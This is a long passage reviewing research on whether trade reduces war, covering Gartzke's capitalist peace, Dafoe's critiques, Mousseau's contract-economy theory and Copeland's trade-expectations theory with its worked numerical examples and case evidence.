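Ahsan, Panza and Song, in *Atlantic Trade and the Decline of Conflict in Europe*, use the weather as an instrument. They study 1640 to 1850, when wars within Europe became less common and trade across the Atlantic grew. Good trade records do not exist for most of this period, so they infer trade from wheat prices. If merchants can ship wheat cheaply between markets, a large price difference will not last, because they will buy where wheat is cheap and sell where it is expensive. Closer links between European and American prices therefore suggest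 more trade.

War can also affect wheat prices, so Ahsan and colleagues use changes in Atlantic winds and tropical cyclones, which made the crossing easier or more dangerous regardless of politics. They estimate that the growth of Atlantic trade lowered the chance that a conflict would begin in Europe by 14.35 per cent, from a baseline of 2.30 per cent to 1.97 per cent.

There is evidence that Atlantic trade encouraged peace in two ways. It raised real wages in Europe and reduced the size of European armies, perhaps because recruits became more expensive. The prospect of losing the trade also discouraged governments from fighting.

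The weather could also have affected war by routes other than trade. Winds that delayed merchant ships also delayed fleets, and Atlantic weather affected European harvests, which in turn affected tax revenue and unrest. Tropical cyclones are less likely to have affected those harvests, though they could also sink warships.

This trade was also with third parties rather than between the countries that might fight. Britain and France, for example, could each trade with the Americas without trading much with each other. In Martin, Mayer and Thoenig's theory, trade with third parties encourages war only if war leaves that trade mostly intact. In this period European navies and privateers attacked enemy merchant ships, so a war in Europe put Atlantic trade at risk. Under their theory, more of this trade should then discourage war, so the result only appears to contradict it.

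The result concerns only peace within Europe. Atlantic trade in these centuries included the slave trade and depended heavily on colonial conquest, and a fall in the number of European wars does not reflect that violence.

### Whether war stops trade

The opportunity-cost argument needs war to interrupt trade. If enemies could keep trading as before, trade would give them no reason to avoid fighting.

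Levy and Barbieri tested whether war reduces trade, using seven pairs of countries since 1870. They compared the course of each pair's trade before a war with its course during and after it. In most cases war had no significant effect on trade. Trade sometimes fell for a while, but the drop was usually not permanent, and trade often grew after the war.

Seven cases is a small sample, and yearly trade fluctuates so much that even a large fall may not be statistically significant for a single pair of countries. In *Collateral Damage* (2005, published 2010), Glick and Taylor applied a gravity model to data from 1870 onward for almost all countries with available figures. They found that war caused large and lasting losses of trade between enemies and also reduced trade with neutral countries. For the two world wars, they judged the cost of lost trade to be of the same order as direct costs such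 as the loss of life.

Glick and Taylor's result covers many more pairs of states, so it is the better guide to the average war, but it does not rule out the cases that Levy and Barbieri found. Mariya Grinberg, a political scientist who studies trade between enemies, argues that governments choose which goods to stop trading. They tend to keep trading goods that the enemy could not turn into military strength soon enough to affect the war, and goods that their own economies badly need. If leaders expect to make such exceptions, they have less to fear from a war than peacetime trade figures suggest, because the goods that would be hardest to replace may still be traded.

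Smaller conflicts can also be costly. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig estimate that trade took about 17 years to recover from a dispute. If it fell by 30 per cent at first and then recovered evenly, the two countries would lose about two and a half years' worth of trade. The economic loss would be much smaller, because a country that replaces imports costing 100 with substitutes costing 110 is worse off by only 10.

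Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui (2026), in *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade*, built a monthly measure of hostility between countries from GDELT, a database of events in news reports. They distinguished fighting, military posture, sanctions-related hostility and routine diplomatic quarrels. Fighting and sanctions-related hostility both reduced trade substantially. Diplomatic quarrels made up most of the measured hostility but had no effect on trade, and military posture did not explain the losses either. When one country retaliated against another, the losses built up over several months.

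If threats and displays of force do little harm to trade, a government risks little trade by making them, unless it thinks they may lead to fighting or sanctions. The prospect of losing trade should therefore restrain governments more from using force than from threatening it. This fits Oneal and Russett's estimates, in which trade reduced fatal disputes more than it reduced disputes in general.

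Aizenman and colleagues also found that over the past decade governments increasingly used economic pressure in place of military confrontation. They estimate that worsening relations have put about $334 billion of international trade at risk, half of it between the United States and China. Those two countries have not fought each other in that time, so a government can lose much of its trade with a rival without going to war. Each round of sanctions leaves both sides with less trade to lose if they fight.

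## Gartzke: open capital markets and development instead of trade

Countries that trade heavily tend to be richer and to let money cross their borders more freely. Researchers who measure only trade may therefore attribute peace to it when something else is the cause. In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), the American political scientist Erik Gartzke argued that researchers had made this mistake about both trade and democracy. The capitalist peace is the claim that open markets, capital flows and economic development lower the chance of conflict more than trade in goods or democracy do. The idea that capitalism makes states peaceful goes back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, but earlier researchers had mostly treated it as a qualification to the Kantian peace, while Gartzke proposed it as a replacement.

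### Land, policy and capital

Development makes conquest less profitable. In a farming country most wealth is in the land, so an army can capture it by taking territory. In a rich industrial country most income comes from skills, machinery and organisation, which an occupier would find hard to keep going. Buying the products is usually cheaper than seizing the factory. But development also pays for ships, aircraft and foreign bases, so rich states can fight far from home, which most poor states can't do. Gartzke therefore expected development to reduce conflict between neighbours, who often quarrel over territory, and to increase it between distant states.

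The argument about land does not cover every rich country. Kuwait was rich when Iraq invaded it in 1990, but its wealth was mostly oil, which a conqueror can pump and sell.

States that no longer want each other's land may still disagree about policy, such as who should govern a third country. Gartzke's second mechanism is that states with similar aims have fewer such disagreements to fight over. Researchers usually measure how similar two countries' aims are by how often they vote the same way in the UN General Assembly.

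The third mechanism depends on investors, who dislike political risk and may move their capital out of a country whose government threatens another. If the government persists anyway, its opponent learns that the threat is serious, and the two can settle without fighting. Gartzke had developed this argument with Li and Boehmer in 2001.

### Why a more expensive war may be just as likely

In the formal model that Gartzke and colleagues used in 2001, A and B dispute a prize worth 1. B would win a war with probability p. War would cost each side c and destroy economic ties worth h to each. Only B knows how much it cares about the prize, a value t that may lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If A offers B a share d, B accepts when

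t × d + h ≥ t × p − c

which is the same as

d ≥ p − (c + h)/t

A sets its offer to suit the average B, whose t is 0.5:

d = p − 2(c + h)

Any B with t above 0.5 rejects this offer and fights. That cutoff does not depend on h because A offers less when the ties are closer, as in their numerical example with a prize of 100. Half of the possible Bs therefore fight, whatever the ties are worth. The cutoff does not depend on c either, so in this model a more destructive war would be no less likely.

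An exception arises when A has nothing left to demand. Suppose p is 0.5, c is 0.2 and there are no economic ties. A offers 0.1, and half of the possible Bs fight. With ties worth 0.1, the formula gives an offer of −0.1, but A cannot take more than the whole prize, so it offers 0. Every B with t up to 0.6 accepts, and the share that fights falls to 40 per cent.

Gartzke and colleagues think that the opportunity cost of losing economic ties can deter states only in minor disputes, where the prize is small compared with what the two sides would lose. Most militarized disputes are minor, so on this reasoning the deterrent could explain a good part of the statistical link between trade and fewer disputes, even if it does little to prevent major wars.

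Like the numerical example, the model depends on A aiming its offer at the average opponent. If A instead chooses the offer with the best expected return, it offers p − (c + h), or nothing if that is negative. Even the most determined B accepts, so there is no war with or without economic ties. The model therefore gives little reason to reject the opportunity-cost account.

### How breaking economic ties can replace fighting

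Gartzke and colleagues then let B break the economic ties before A makes its offer. If B intends to fight, it loses nothing extra by doing this, because the war would destroy the ties anyway, but if it would rather settle, it gives up something of value. Only the more determined Bs break the ties, so A can tell them apart and makes them a better offer.

All the Bs that keep the ties settle, but half of those that break them still fight, because A again aims its offer at the average B in that group. If 40 per cent of possible Bs break the ties, 20 per cent of all possible Bs fight, compared with 50 per cent when B could not signal.

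For this to work between real states, a government must be able to interrupt the economic tie, and the interruption should hurt its opponent as well as itself. Gartzke and colleagues compare a government that harms only itself to a man who cuts off his own limb, which proves his resolve but leaves him in a worse position to bargain.

They argue that capital meets these conditions better than trade does. Countries sometimes go on trading with an enemy, but investors react even to the threat of losses, and a government can nationalise a foreign-owned factory. France and Britain put pressure on Germany in 1911 by withdrawing funds. Ordinary capital flight fits the conditions less well, because when investors leave a country whose government has made threats, the loss falls mainly on that country.

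In *Observing the capitalist peace*, Dafoe and Kelsey (2014) looked for this kind of signalling in six conflicts where it should have been easiest to find. They used press reports, government documents and other sources to check whether the people involved noticed the confrontation's market costs and drew the right conclusions about each side's resolve. They concluded that such signalling may play a part in major conflicts but probably explains little of the link between open capital markets and peace. They do not dispute the link, so something else about countries with open capital markets may account for it.

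### Estimates for 1951 to 1985

Gartzke and colleagues tested their theory on politically relevant pairs of states. They measured capital openness by counting how many of eight kinds of restriction a government placed on foreign exchange and payments. They scored each pair by its more restrictive member. Their other two measures were foreign direct investment relative to GDP and whether two countries tied their currencies to the same foreign currency, such as the dollar, or cooperated in the European Monetary System.

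Their fullest model gives these estimates for two neighbouring states that are not allies:

| Conditions | Annual chance that a dispute begins |
|---|---|
| Average capital openness, investment and trade | 1.05% |
| Shared currency area | 0.54% |
| Capital openness and investment each one standard deviation higher | 0.28% |
| All of the above, and trade dependence one standard deviation higher | 0.13% |

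These are large effects, but figures on foreign investment were so scarce that the model uses only 2,133 of the original 20,990 dyad-years. If disputes were as common in this sample as in the full data, it would include only about 60. The estimate for a shared currency area is far from statistically significant in this model, so the fall from 1.05 to 0.54 per cent could easily be due to chance. The estimate was significant in larger samples without the investment measure.

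Pairs of countries tended to have more disputes when one pegged its currency directly to the other's, so not every monetary tie went with peace. Gartzke and colleagues suspect this reflects old colonial ties, since former colonies often kept such a peg while resenting it. The finding also fits Hirschman's concern about unequal dependence, because the pegging country gives up control of its monetary policy to the other.

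They concluded that capital and currency ties absorb much of the influence of trade. Their results for trade are less clear than that:

| Variables in the model | Dyad-years | Trade coefficient | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and the usual controls | 20,990 | −6.3 | No |
| Adding currency ties and capital openness | 9,303 | −0.04 | No |
| Adding foreign investment as well | 2,133 | −30.5 | Yes |

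Trade had no significant effect even in the model without the capital variables, so there was no clear effect for them to explain away. In the model with all the capital variables, trade had a large and significant effect. The samples differ so much between models that the change may reflect which countries remain more than the effect of capital.

Gartzke and colleagues tested whether missing data affected their results by filling the gaps in four economic variables, first with high values and then with low ones. The results for those variables stayed much the same. This is a useful check on whether capital matters, but it does not explain why the effect of trade appears in one sample and not in another.

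### Estimates for 1950 to 1992

The 2007 article used a larger dataset covering all pairs of states. In the baseline model, which leaves out the capitalist variables, trade dependence had a coefficient of −37.8 and was statistically significant. Once Gartzke added financial openness, the coefficient shrank to −16.9 and was no longer significant.

On Oneal and Russett's measure of trade dependence, a coefficient of −37.8 means that extra trade worth 1 per cent of GDP lowers the odds of a dispute by about 31 per cent, and a coefficient of −16.9 means that it lowers them by about 16 per cent. Gartzke's best estimate was therefore that trade still reduced disputes, but by about half as much as before.

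Trade may still have an effect even though its estimate is no longer significant. If an estimate of −16.9 is not significant at the 5 per cent level, its margin of error is at least 16.9 in each direction. The data are therefore compatible with no effect, but also with an effect of −33.8, almost as large as in the baseline.

Gartzke's measure of financial openness also partly measures openness to trade. The index comes from the 2001 paper and covers eight restrictions, some of which concern trade as much as investment. These include import surcharges, deposits that importers must pay in advance, and limits on payments for current transactions, which include purchases of foreign goods. When financial openness accounts for some of the effect otherwise attributed to trade in a regression, the reason may simply be that the index also measures trade policy.

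Even with a pure measure of capital openness, a regression could miss part of trade's effect on peace. Firms that sell abroad want to be able to move money, so growing trade may lead governments to relax capital controls. If relaxing them reduces conflict, trade has contributed to peace indirectly, but a regression that holds financial openness constant leaves out that contribution. Wesseler finds that countries vote more alike when they depend more on each other's trade, so Gartzke's use of voting to control for shared interests may also hide part of trade's effect.

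Financial openness was strongly associated with peace. The pairs of states least integrated into world financial markets were about five times as likely to have a dispute as the most integrated pairs.

Studies of capital have the same problem of reverse causation as studies of trade, because governments that expect a conflict have good reason to restrict the movement of money. In 2001 Gartzke and colleagues used the previous year's openness to reduce this problem, but a government may expect a conflict more than a year ahead. Politics is less likely to have influenced the evidence from air routes, but that evidence is about trade, and we can learn little from it about capital controls.

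### Development: fewer disputes nearby, more at a distance

As Gartzke had expected, richer neighbours had fewer disputes with each other than poorer neighbours did, while richer pairs of distant states had more disputes than poorer pairs.

To test this, researchers let the effect of income depend on location:

effect of income = b₁ + b₂ × neighbours

The variable "neighbours" is 1 if two countries are neighbours and 0 otherwise. For countries that are not neighbours, the effect is b₁, which is positive. For neighbours, it is b₁ + b₂, which is negative because b₂ is negative and larger in magnitude than b₁.

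Martin, Mayer and Thoenig found the opposite pattern for trade with third countries, which went with more disputes between neighbours and fewer between distant states. Rich countries are often open to trade as well, so the effects of development and trade may partly cancel out in many pairs of countries.

The result for distant pairs is also a reason not to describe rich countries as generally peaceful. They can use force in distant places where poorer states could not intervene. The United States could fight Iraq in 1991 because it could move a large army to the other side of the world.

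### Missing countries and missing years

Gartzke's sample shrinks by 41 per cent across the models, from 282,287 to 166,140 dyad-years. The change in the trade coefficient could therefore be due to the lost observations rather than the added variables. One test is to rerun the baseline model on the smaller sample. If trade is still significant there, the lost observations do not explain the change. Gartzke checked whether the smaller sample explained his results and reported that it did not.

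In *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace*, Dafoe (2011) disputed Gartzke's claim that the capitalist variables explain why democracies seldom fight each other. Dafoe found that this result depended on leaving out certain communist countries and all years before 1966, adding controls for region, and using a badly specified control for time.

The omissions result from the measure of financial openness. It uses the International Monetary Fund's records of financial restrictions, which start in 1966 in the data that Gartzke and colleagues collected, and the Soviet Union was not a member of the Fund. The smaller sample therefore has gaps among pairs of democracies and their communist rivals, where we would look for conflict. This leaves fewer hostile non-democracies to compare with democracies.

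Regional controls can also hide a real effect. Many democracies are in Western Europe, which has been peaceful since 1945. A control for region compares European pairs mainly with one another, so it removes part of the contrast between democratic Europe and less democratic regions. This is correct if Europe is peaceful for another reason, such as American protection, but it understates the effect of democracy if democracy made the region peaceful.

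Dafoe's criticism restores much of the evidence for the democratic peace. It also gives us a reason to doubt that financial openness had displaced trade as an explanation for peace, though it does not show that trade reduces conflict. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, traded little and had repeated confrontations, so leaving out such pairs probably understates any effect trade has in reducing conflict. The trade coefficient fell when Gartzke moved to a sample with fewer such pairs. To find out how much of the fall this explains, researchers would have to examine trade in as much detail as Dafoe examined democracy.

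### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Critics of the democratic peace can always suggest another influence that researchers have not measured. Imai and Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, asked how strong such an influence would have to be to explain the whole relationship between democracy and peace.

The method goes back to the debate about smoking in the 1950s. Smokers were about nine times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer, and some sceptics suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and cancer. The statistician Jerome Cornfield pointed out that such a gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and nobody had found one.

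By the same reasoning, Imai and Lo calculated that a hidden cause of the democratic peace would have to be 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs. They describe the link between democracy and peace as at least five times as robust as the link between smoking and lung cancer.

The figure of 47 is for wars, which are extremely rare between democracies. For militarized disputes of all kinds, the minimum is only about 2.1 to 2.6, depending on the definition of democracy. These smaller figures are the relevant ones because Gartzke's regressions are mostly about disputes, but they are still too large for financial openness to explain the relationship over the whole period. With one standard measure of democracy, a hidden cause would have to be at least 2.2 times as common among democratic pairs as among other pairs, and financial openness was only about 1.3 times as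 common. But for disputes in the 1980s alone, financial openness met the minimum when Imai and Lo used Gartzke's definition of democracy.

Meeting the minimum shows only that financial openness could explain the relationship. Failing to meet it is more informative because it rules out financial openness as the sole explanation, though open capital markets may still be one of several things that reduce conflict.

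The evidence about trade is much weaker by this standard. Oneal and Russett estimate that pairs that depend on trade with each other have a 43 per cent lower chance of a dispute, so the risk for other pairs is about 1.75 times as high (1/0.57). A hidden cause that was 1.75 times as common among close trading partners might be enough to explain the difference. The comparison is rough because their estimate already accounts for some other influences. But good political relations could easily be that much more common among close trading partners, especially since Fan and colleagues found that better relations increase trade. The case for trade is therefore no stronger because democracy passes this test so easily.

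### Mousseau: peace from contracts with strangers

The American political scientist Michael Mousseau agrees with Gartzke that economics explains more of the peace than democracy does, but he has a different explanation. In *Capitalist Development and Civil War*, Mousseau (2012) says the important factor is how most citizens make a living. In some economies most people depend on contracts they make in the market, while in others they rely more on family, patrons or other personal ties. Mousseau argues that people who live by contract come to want freedom, peace and the democratic rule of law for everyone, because they benefit when strangers are free to make agreements and can trust each other to keep them.

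On this account, peace depends on what citizens want, so it doesn't require costly signals or the fear of losing trade. Democracy and peace occur together because the same kind of economy produces both.

Mousseau found that from 1961 to 2001 no civil war, insurgency or rebellion occurred in a country with such an economy. Contract-based economies are also rich, so income could be the real cause. Mousseau tested this by checking which change came first, as Oneal and Russett had done for trade and disputes. A contract-based economy predicted higher income later, but not the reverse. As with trade, a third factor could still cause both.

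In *The Democratic Peace Unraveled* (2013), Mousseau applied the theory to conflict between states, using spending on life insurance as a measure of how much people rely on contracts. Someone who buys life insurance trusts a company of strangers to support their family after they die, while others might rely on relatives. The measure is plausible, but spending on life insurance also depends on income, religion and public pensions.

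Dafoe, Oneal and Russett rechecked this work in 2013. According to PoliSciData's *Democratic Peace Holds After Correcting Data and Imputation Errors*, a summary of their paper, Mousseau had estimated more than 90 per cent of the values of the main economic variable because the actual figures were missing. They also found errors in how he coded conflict and a misleading measure of democracy for pairs of states. They ran 144 versions of the analysis with life insurance included and found strong support for the democratic peace.

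The missing figures are the most serious problem for Mousseau's theory. Researchers have to estimate life-insurance spending from other information about a country. If that information includes its income or political system, the estimates will partly measure those things instead of contracts. It would then be hard to distinguish the theories with a regression, however many observations it used. The 144 tests support democracy's separate role, but if they rely on the same poor measure of contracts, they can't be used to determine how much a contract-based economy contributes to peace.

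Patrick McDonald's *The Invisible Hand of Peace* (2009) also attributes peace to conditions inside countries, in this case private property and competitive markets. He uses statistics and cases from the past two centuries, including the growing friendship between Britain and the United States in the late nineteenth century. He finds that this kind of capitalist peace has been stronger than the peace among democracies, and recommends that American foreign policy promote economic liberalization rather than democracy.

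If Mousseau or McDonald is right, two countries with the right kind of economy might stay at peace even if they traded little with each other, and more trade alone would not restrain a country without such an economy. Studies based on air routes give some reason to think that trade has a separate effect, because a shorter route can increase trade without changing who owns property or how most people earn a living.

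## Copeland: expected loss of trade as a cause of war

Most of the statistical studies use figures for past trade, but a government deciding whether to fight has more reason to think about the trade it will have in the coming years. Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, argued in *Economic Interdependence and War* (1996) that dependence on trade keeps a state peaceful as long as its leaders expect the trade to last, but pushes it towards war if they expect to lose it. He developed this theory further in a 2015 book with the same title.

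Copeland used the theory to argue that Germany and Japan went to war in the late 1930s because other countries had raised trade barriers and neither government expected the old levels of trade to return. The level of dependence alone doesn't explain their decisions. Both countries had depended even more on trade in the 1920s, so if dependence caused war, as Waltz thought, they should have fought earlier. Yet in the late 1930s they still depended more on other countries than the other great powers did, which should have made them the least willing to fight if dependence prevented war.

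The theory can also explain good relations between countries that trade little. From 1971 to 1973 and again in the late 1980s, the Soviet Union had little trade with the United States but expected much more. Copeland thinks this expectation helped make Soviet leaders more cooperative.

### When a dependent state would prefer war

Suppose a country's economy would produce 100 if it had never traded with a certain partner, and produces 110 with open trade. To get the extra 10, it closes some industries and builds others around imported oil. If the partner then stops the trade, the economy falls to 85 rather than 100, because it can't quickly undo these changes. Copeland says that the opportunity-cost argument includes only the gain of 10, while Waltz and other realists look only at the loss of 15. Copeland adds the two and puts the country's dependence at 25.

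What the trade is worth to the country's leaders then depends on how likely they think a cutoff is. An example with larger numbers shows how this could lead to war. Suppose trade is worth +50 if it continues and −80 if the partner cuts it off, and let q be the chance of a cutoff:

value of peace = 50 × (1 − q) − 80 × q = 50 − 130q

If war is worth −10, the country does better by fighting once 50 − 130q falls below −10, that is, once q exceeds 60/130, or about 46 per cent. War is still a loss, but a smaller loss than the country expects from peace.

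| Chance of a cutoff | Peace, low dependence (+5 or −8) | Peace, high dependence (+50 or −80) | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +3.7 | +37 | −10 |
| 50% | −1.5 | −15 | −10 |
| 90% | −6.7 | −67 | −10 |

The country with low dependence never prefers war, because it would lose only 8 even if a cutoff were certain. The country with high dependence has the strongest reason to keep the peace when a cutoff is unlikely, but also the strongest reason to fight when one is likely.

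The −10 for war needs some explanation, because war would normally stop the trade too. War can be better than a cutoff only if the country has a good chance of seizing what it used to buy. Suppose fighting costs 30, victory secures the supplies for good, and defeat leaves the country without them. If w is its chance of winning, then:

value of war = 50 × w − 80 × (1 − w) − 30 = 130w − 110

This comes to −10 when the chance of winning is about 77 per cent. With a 50 per cent chance of winning, the country should fight only if it puts the risk of a cutoff above 73 per cent. With a 25 per cent chance, that risk has to exceed 98 per cent. The theory is therefore more convincing for oil fields and mines, which an army can capture, than for export customers, although colonial powers did take markets by force.

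In Copeland's theory, the value of war also depends on relative power. A large state may profit from attacking a small one whatever it expects from trade, as Iraq would have done if other countries had let it keep Kuwait. The 1996 article therefore concentrates on wars between great powers, which are so destructive that expectations about trade are more likely to determine whether the states fight.

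In the bargaining model, the supplier could prevent such a war by promising to keep trading, but nobody can enforce the promise, and a cutoff would leave the dependent state less able to fight later. This is Fearon's problem of a shift in power, caused here by the loss of trade.

### How fear of a cutoff grows

A state that fears losing its oil supply may build a larger navy or tighten its control over a region that has oil. Its supplier may see this as a threat and restrict exports, which confirms the original fear. Copeland calls this a trade-security spiral. It can continue even if both governments want only their own safety.

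*Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016) is an exchange between Copeland and three reviewers of his book. In it, he says leaders usually understand this danger. The dependent state has a reason to behave moderately so that the trade continues, and the supplier has a reason to build a reputation for reliability. John Mearsheimer, a realist whose work Copeland criticises, expects states to assume the worst about each other, so he has more trouble explaining why trade between rivals such as the United States and China grew for decades.

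A spiral therefore usually starts only after some outside change. *On Economic Interdependence and War* (Morelli and Sonno, 2017) lists six such changes from the book. The supplier may restrict trade because of the dependent state's relations with other great powers, because the dependent state is growing fast enough to become a threat, or because its own raw materials are running out. The supplier may also have to intervene in a third country, either because a small state that both sides need has become unstable or because another great power has acted there. Finally, the supplier's legislature may reject its government's economic policy.

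The last of these happened to the Soviet Union. In 1972 Soviet leaders thought that President Nixon and Henry Kissinger could deliver the trade they had promised. By 1974 the Watergate scandal had weakened the presidency and Congress had reasserted its power over trade. Copeland thinks the Soviets' loss of hope for this trade had much to do with the failure of détente.

Copeland needs such outside changes to show that expectations cause aggression. If a supplier stops trading with a state because the state invaded a neighbour, the aggression came first. Copeland accepts that a state can often restore trade by making concessions. He treats its pessimism as independent of its own conduct only when the supplier demands unreasonable concessions. His extreme example is a demand that the state disarm and let a foreign army occupy it. In most real disputes, it is much harder to say which demands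 are unreasonable.

### Japan in 1941

Japan depended on imported oil, and the United States could stop its own sales and blockade other suppliers. In 1941 Japan held three rounds of negotiations to get Washington to relax its trade sanctions, which from that summer included a cutoff of oil. In late November Japan's leaders concluded that President Roosevelt would not relent, and they moved towards war, although many of them thought Japan would probably lose. In the example above, a poor chance of victory can justify war only if a cutoff is almost certain, as Japan's leaders by then believed it was.

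Copeland argues that Roosevelt refused to lift the sanctions because Japan, if it got its oil back, would probably attack the Soviet Union from the east while Germany was attacking from the west. On this account, Roosevelt knew the sanctions would push Japan south and into a war with the United States.

Patrick Shea, one of the roundtable's reviewers, objects that if Japan feared losing its trade, it should have attacked before the embargo, or even before world trade collapsed after 1929. Copeland answers that nobody in the 1920s foresaw the collapse, and that states try diplomacy before they fight. His answer is reasonable, since Japan still hoped for a deal until November.

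Shea's other objection is harder to answer. Copeland agrees that Japan was determined to attack either north or south, so the loss of trade explains why it fought the United States but not why it went to war at all. Better prospects for trade would have given Japan the oil to fight the Soviet Union. Richard Maass, another reviewer, points out that the negotiations failed because Japan would not promise to leave the Soviet Union alone. Japan was therefore pessimistic about trade partly because of its own war plans.

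Benjamin Fordham, the third reviewer, thinks Copeland gives too little weight to Japanese domestic politics. Meeting records may contain little about domestic pressure because assassinations and other pressures had already helped determine who attended the meetings. Copeland replies that members of the government still disagreed in 1941, and that those who wanted a deal prevailed through all three rounds of talks. But we can't learn from the records what different leaders would have done with the same information.

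### Forty cases between 1790 and 1991

No surveys record how much trade past leaders expected, so Copeland relied mainly on historical documents. Copeland's 2015 book covers 40 periods between 1790 and 1991 in which great powers moved towards a crisis or war, or ended a long rivalry. For each period, Copeland asked whether economic interdependence played an important part and, if so, which theory best explained what the leaders did. Interdependence played an important part in 30 of the 40.

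Copeland's percentages correspond to these numbers of cases:

| Theory | Cases it helps to explain | Share of the 30 relevant cases | Share of all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade expectations | 26 | 86.7% | 65% |
| Economic realism (dependence itself leads to conflict) | 11 | 36.7% | 27.5% |
| Opportunity cost | 3 | 10% | 7.5% |

The numbers add up to more than 30 because more than one theory can help explain a case. Copeland also counts partial explanations, so not all of the 26 are wars that would have been avoided if trade had looked more secure.

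Fordham doubts that one scholar could judge so many cases properly. The archives are enormous and in several languages, and the book covers some cases in a few sentences. It attributes the European wars of 1792 to 1801 to ideology, with two citations. Copeland replies that the cases he treated briefly were mostly the ten that had little to do with trade, where he accepted the consensus of historians. That is a sensible way to save space, but readers still have to rely on his judgement that trade mattered little in those cases.

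Fordham also complains that the book never defines a great power. China counts as one in the Opium War of 1839–42 and in its conflicts with Japan, but not in the Korean War. Copeland offers to drop the two Sino-Japanese wars, which he had credited to other theories. His own theory would then account for 26 of 38 cases, or 68 per cent. Fordham asks why the Cold War makes up eleven cases and the Napoleonic Wars only one. Copeland says he divided periods according to shifts in behaviour, the region in dispute and whether events were independent. He adds that splitting up the Napoleonic Wars would have given his theory more successes.

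### What the cases leave out

The more serious problem is that nearly all the cases involve a crisis, a war or a rivalry. Suppose there were 200 periods in which great powers depended on trade, and 30 of them ended in a crisis. Leaders feared a cutoff before 26 of the 30, or 87 per cent. If they had the same fear in 147 of the 170 peaceful periods, or 86 per cent, knowing about it would barely help us predict a crisis. If they had it in only 17 of the peaceful periods, a crisis would follow such fears 60 per cent of the time and occur in under 3 per cent of the other periods. Copeland's 26 cases are consistent with both possibilities, so they can't show how much such fears raise the risk of a crisis.

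Copeland tries to address this by comparing years within each case to see whether tension rose when trade expectations worsened. This provides some evidence that the two move together. But as Fordham says, these years all led up to a crisis, so the method leaves out long periods of calm, such as the one between Britain and the United States after they settled their dispute over Venezuela's border in the 1890s.

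Morelli and Sonno argue that the selection of cases is especially biased against the opportunity-cost theory. According to that theory, trade prevents wars, so its successes are mostly cases in which nothing happened. Its score of 3 out of 40 is therefore not evidence that the theory is wrong.

Gartzke (2017), in *Theoretical and Methodological Reflections on Economic Interdependence and War*, adds that trade may stop countries from becoming rivals, in which case a study of rivals would miss trade's main effect. Gartzke also thinks that focusing on great powers makes it harder to separate cause from effect, because countries often become great powers by growing rich through trade.

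Copeland replies to Fordham that he included some cases that did not suit his argument, such as the Belgian crisis of 1830, to avoid charges of bias. These cases help show that he did not pick only favourable crises, but his sample still lacks peaceful periods. The 40 cases are good evidence that leaders have often worried about future access to trade before a crisis, but they do not show how often such worries lead to war.

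### Is this a new theory?

Fordham thinks Copeland has improved the opportunity-cost argument rather than replaced it. A state would lose its future trade by fighting, and researchers use this year's trade only as a stand-in for that. Gartzke agrees that every version of the argument is about the future, since a loss that has already happened can't deter anyone.

Copeland answers that his theory differs because it includes the cost of adjusting to a trade cutoff and assumes that leaders care about their state's power and security rather than the welfare of its people. Such leaders may start a war to prevent their state's decline even when no group at home wants one.

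Fordham is right about the peaceful half of the theory. The opportunity-cost argument already predicts that trade won't restrain a state that expects no further trade with a rival, because war has no trade left to destroy. Copeland adds a new reason for the state to attack. In the earlier example, when the high-dependence country expects a cutoff, war might recover what it is about to lose.

Gartzke also doubts the size of the effect, because trade between two countries is rarely large enough to change the cost of a major war very much. Gartzke estimates that it was large enough in fewer than 4 per cent of pairs after the Second World War. Copeland could reply, as he argues in the 1996 article, that a small import bill can include oil on which the whole economy depends. Even so, the theory would apply to only a few pairs of countries and a few kinds of goods.

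Maass, who is more sympathetic than Fordham, notes that most of the conflicts in the book started because two powers wanted control of a third place, as Japan and Russia did in Korea and Manchuria, rather than because one great power stopped trading with another. The two-country worked examples therefore do not describe most of the evidence. Copeland replies that his theory includes third parties among the outside factors that can start a spiral.

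Maass also asks why a powerful state would trade with a rival that gains more from the exchange and may later become dangerous. Copeland answers that trade gives the stronger state leverage. The United States accepted China's faster growth from 1985 to 2010, and in return China had a reason to cooperate. However, this leverage comes from the possibility of a cutoff, which Copeland thinks can also drive a dependent state to war. A supplier that threatens a cutoff too often may lose the cooperation it sought through trade.

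Shea questions Copeland's assumption that leaders value the distant future as much as the present. A country that loses its trade can rebuild its industries, so in the example its economy would eventually recover from 85 to 100. Copeland answers that security depends on relative strength. If the country takes five years to recover while its rivals grow to 115, 120 and 130, it has still fallen behind. This supports his point about great powers that fear one another, but a government that cared mainly about its citizens' living standards would have less reason to fight over a temporary loss.

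The theory also needs to explain where expectations come from. Gartzke points out that leaders can be wrong about future trade, and that two governments may fight over a cutoff that neither intended. The theory then depends on beliefs as much as on trade, and Gartzke finds that Copeland says too little about how leaders form them. The political scientist Jack Snyder attributes Japan's path to war to a militaristic culture that took hold after 1930, which would be one source of such beliefs. In his review of Copeland's book, *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* (2015), Snyder praises the theory and historical research but thinks the book leaves open important questions about how to develop and test the theory.

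### Statistical tests

Oneal and Russett tested the theory in their 2001 paper by assuming that leaders expect recent trends to continue. They used their distributed-lag model to estimate the risk of a fatal dispute for three imaginary pairs of neighbours. All three pairs end up with the same trade, worth 1.25 per cent of GDP to the less dependent state, but they reach it in different ways:

| Trade over the previous seven years | Annual chance of a fatal dispute |
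|---|---|
| Steady at 1.25% of GDP | 0.58% |
| Rising from zero to 1.25% | 0.61% |
| Falling from 2.5% to 1.25% | 0.55% |

If falling trade makes leaders pessimistic, Copeland's theory predicts the highest risk for the third pair, but that pair has the lowest. The differences are small, and Oneal and Russett conclude that expectations, at least when inferred from past trends, are not an important cause of disputes. Their 1997 paper reported a result closer to Copeland's theory: countries whose trade was both high and rising benefited most.

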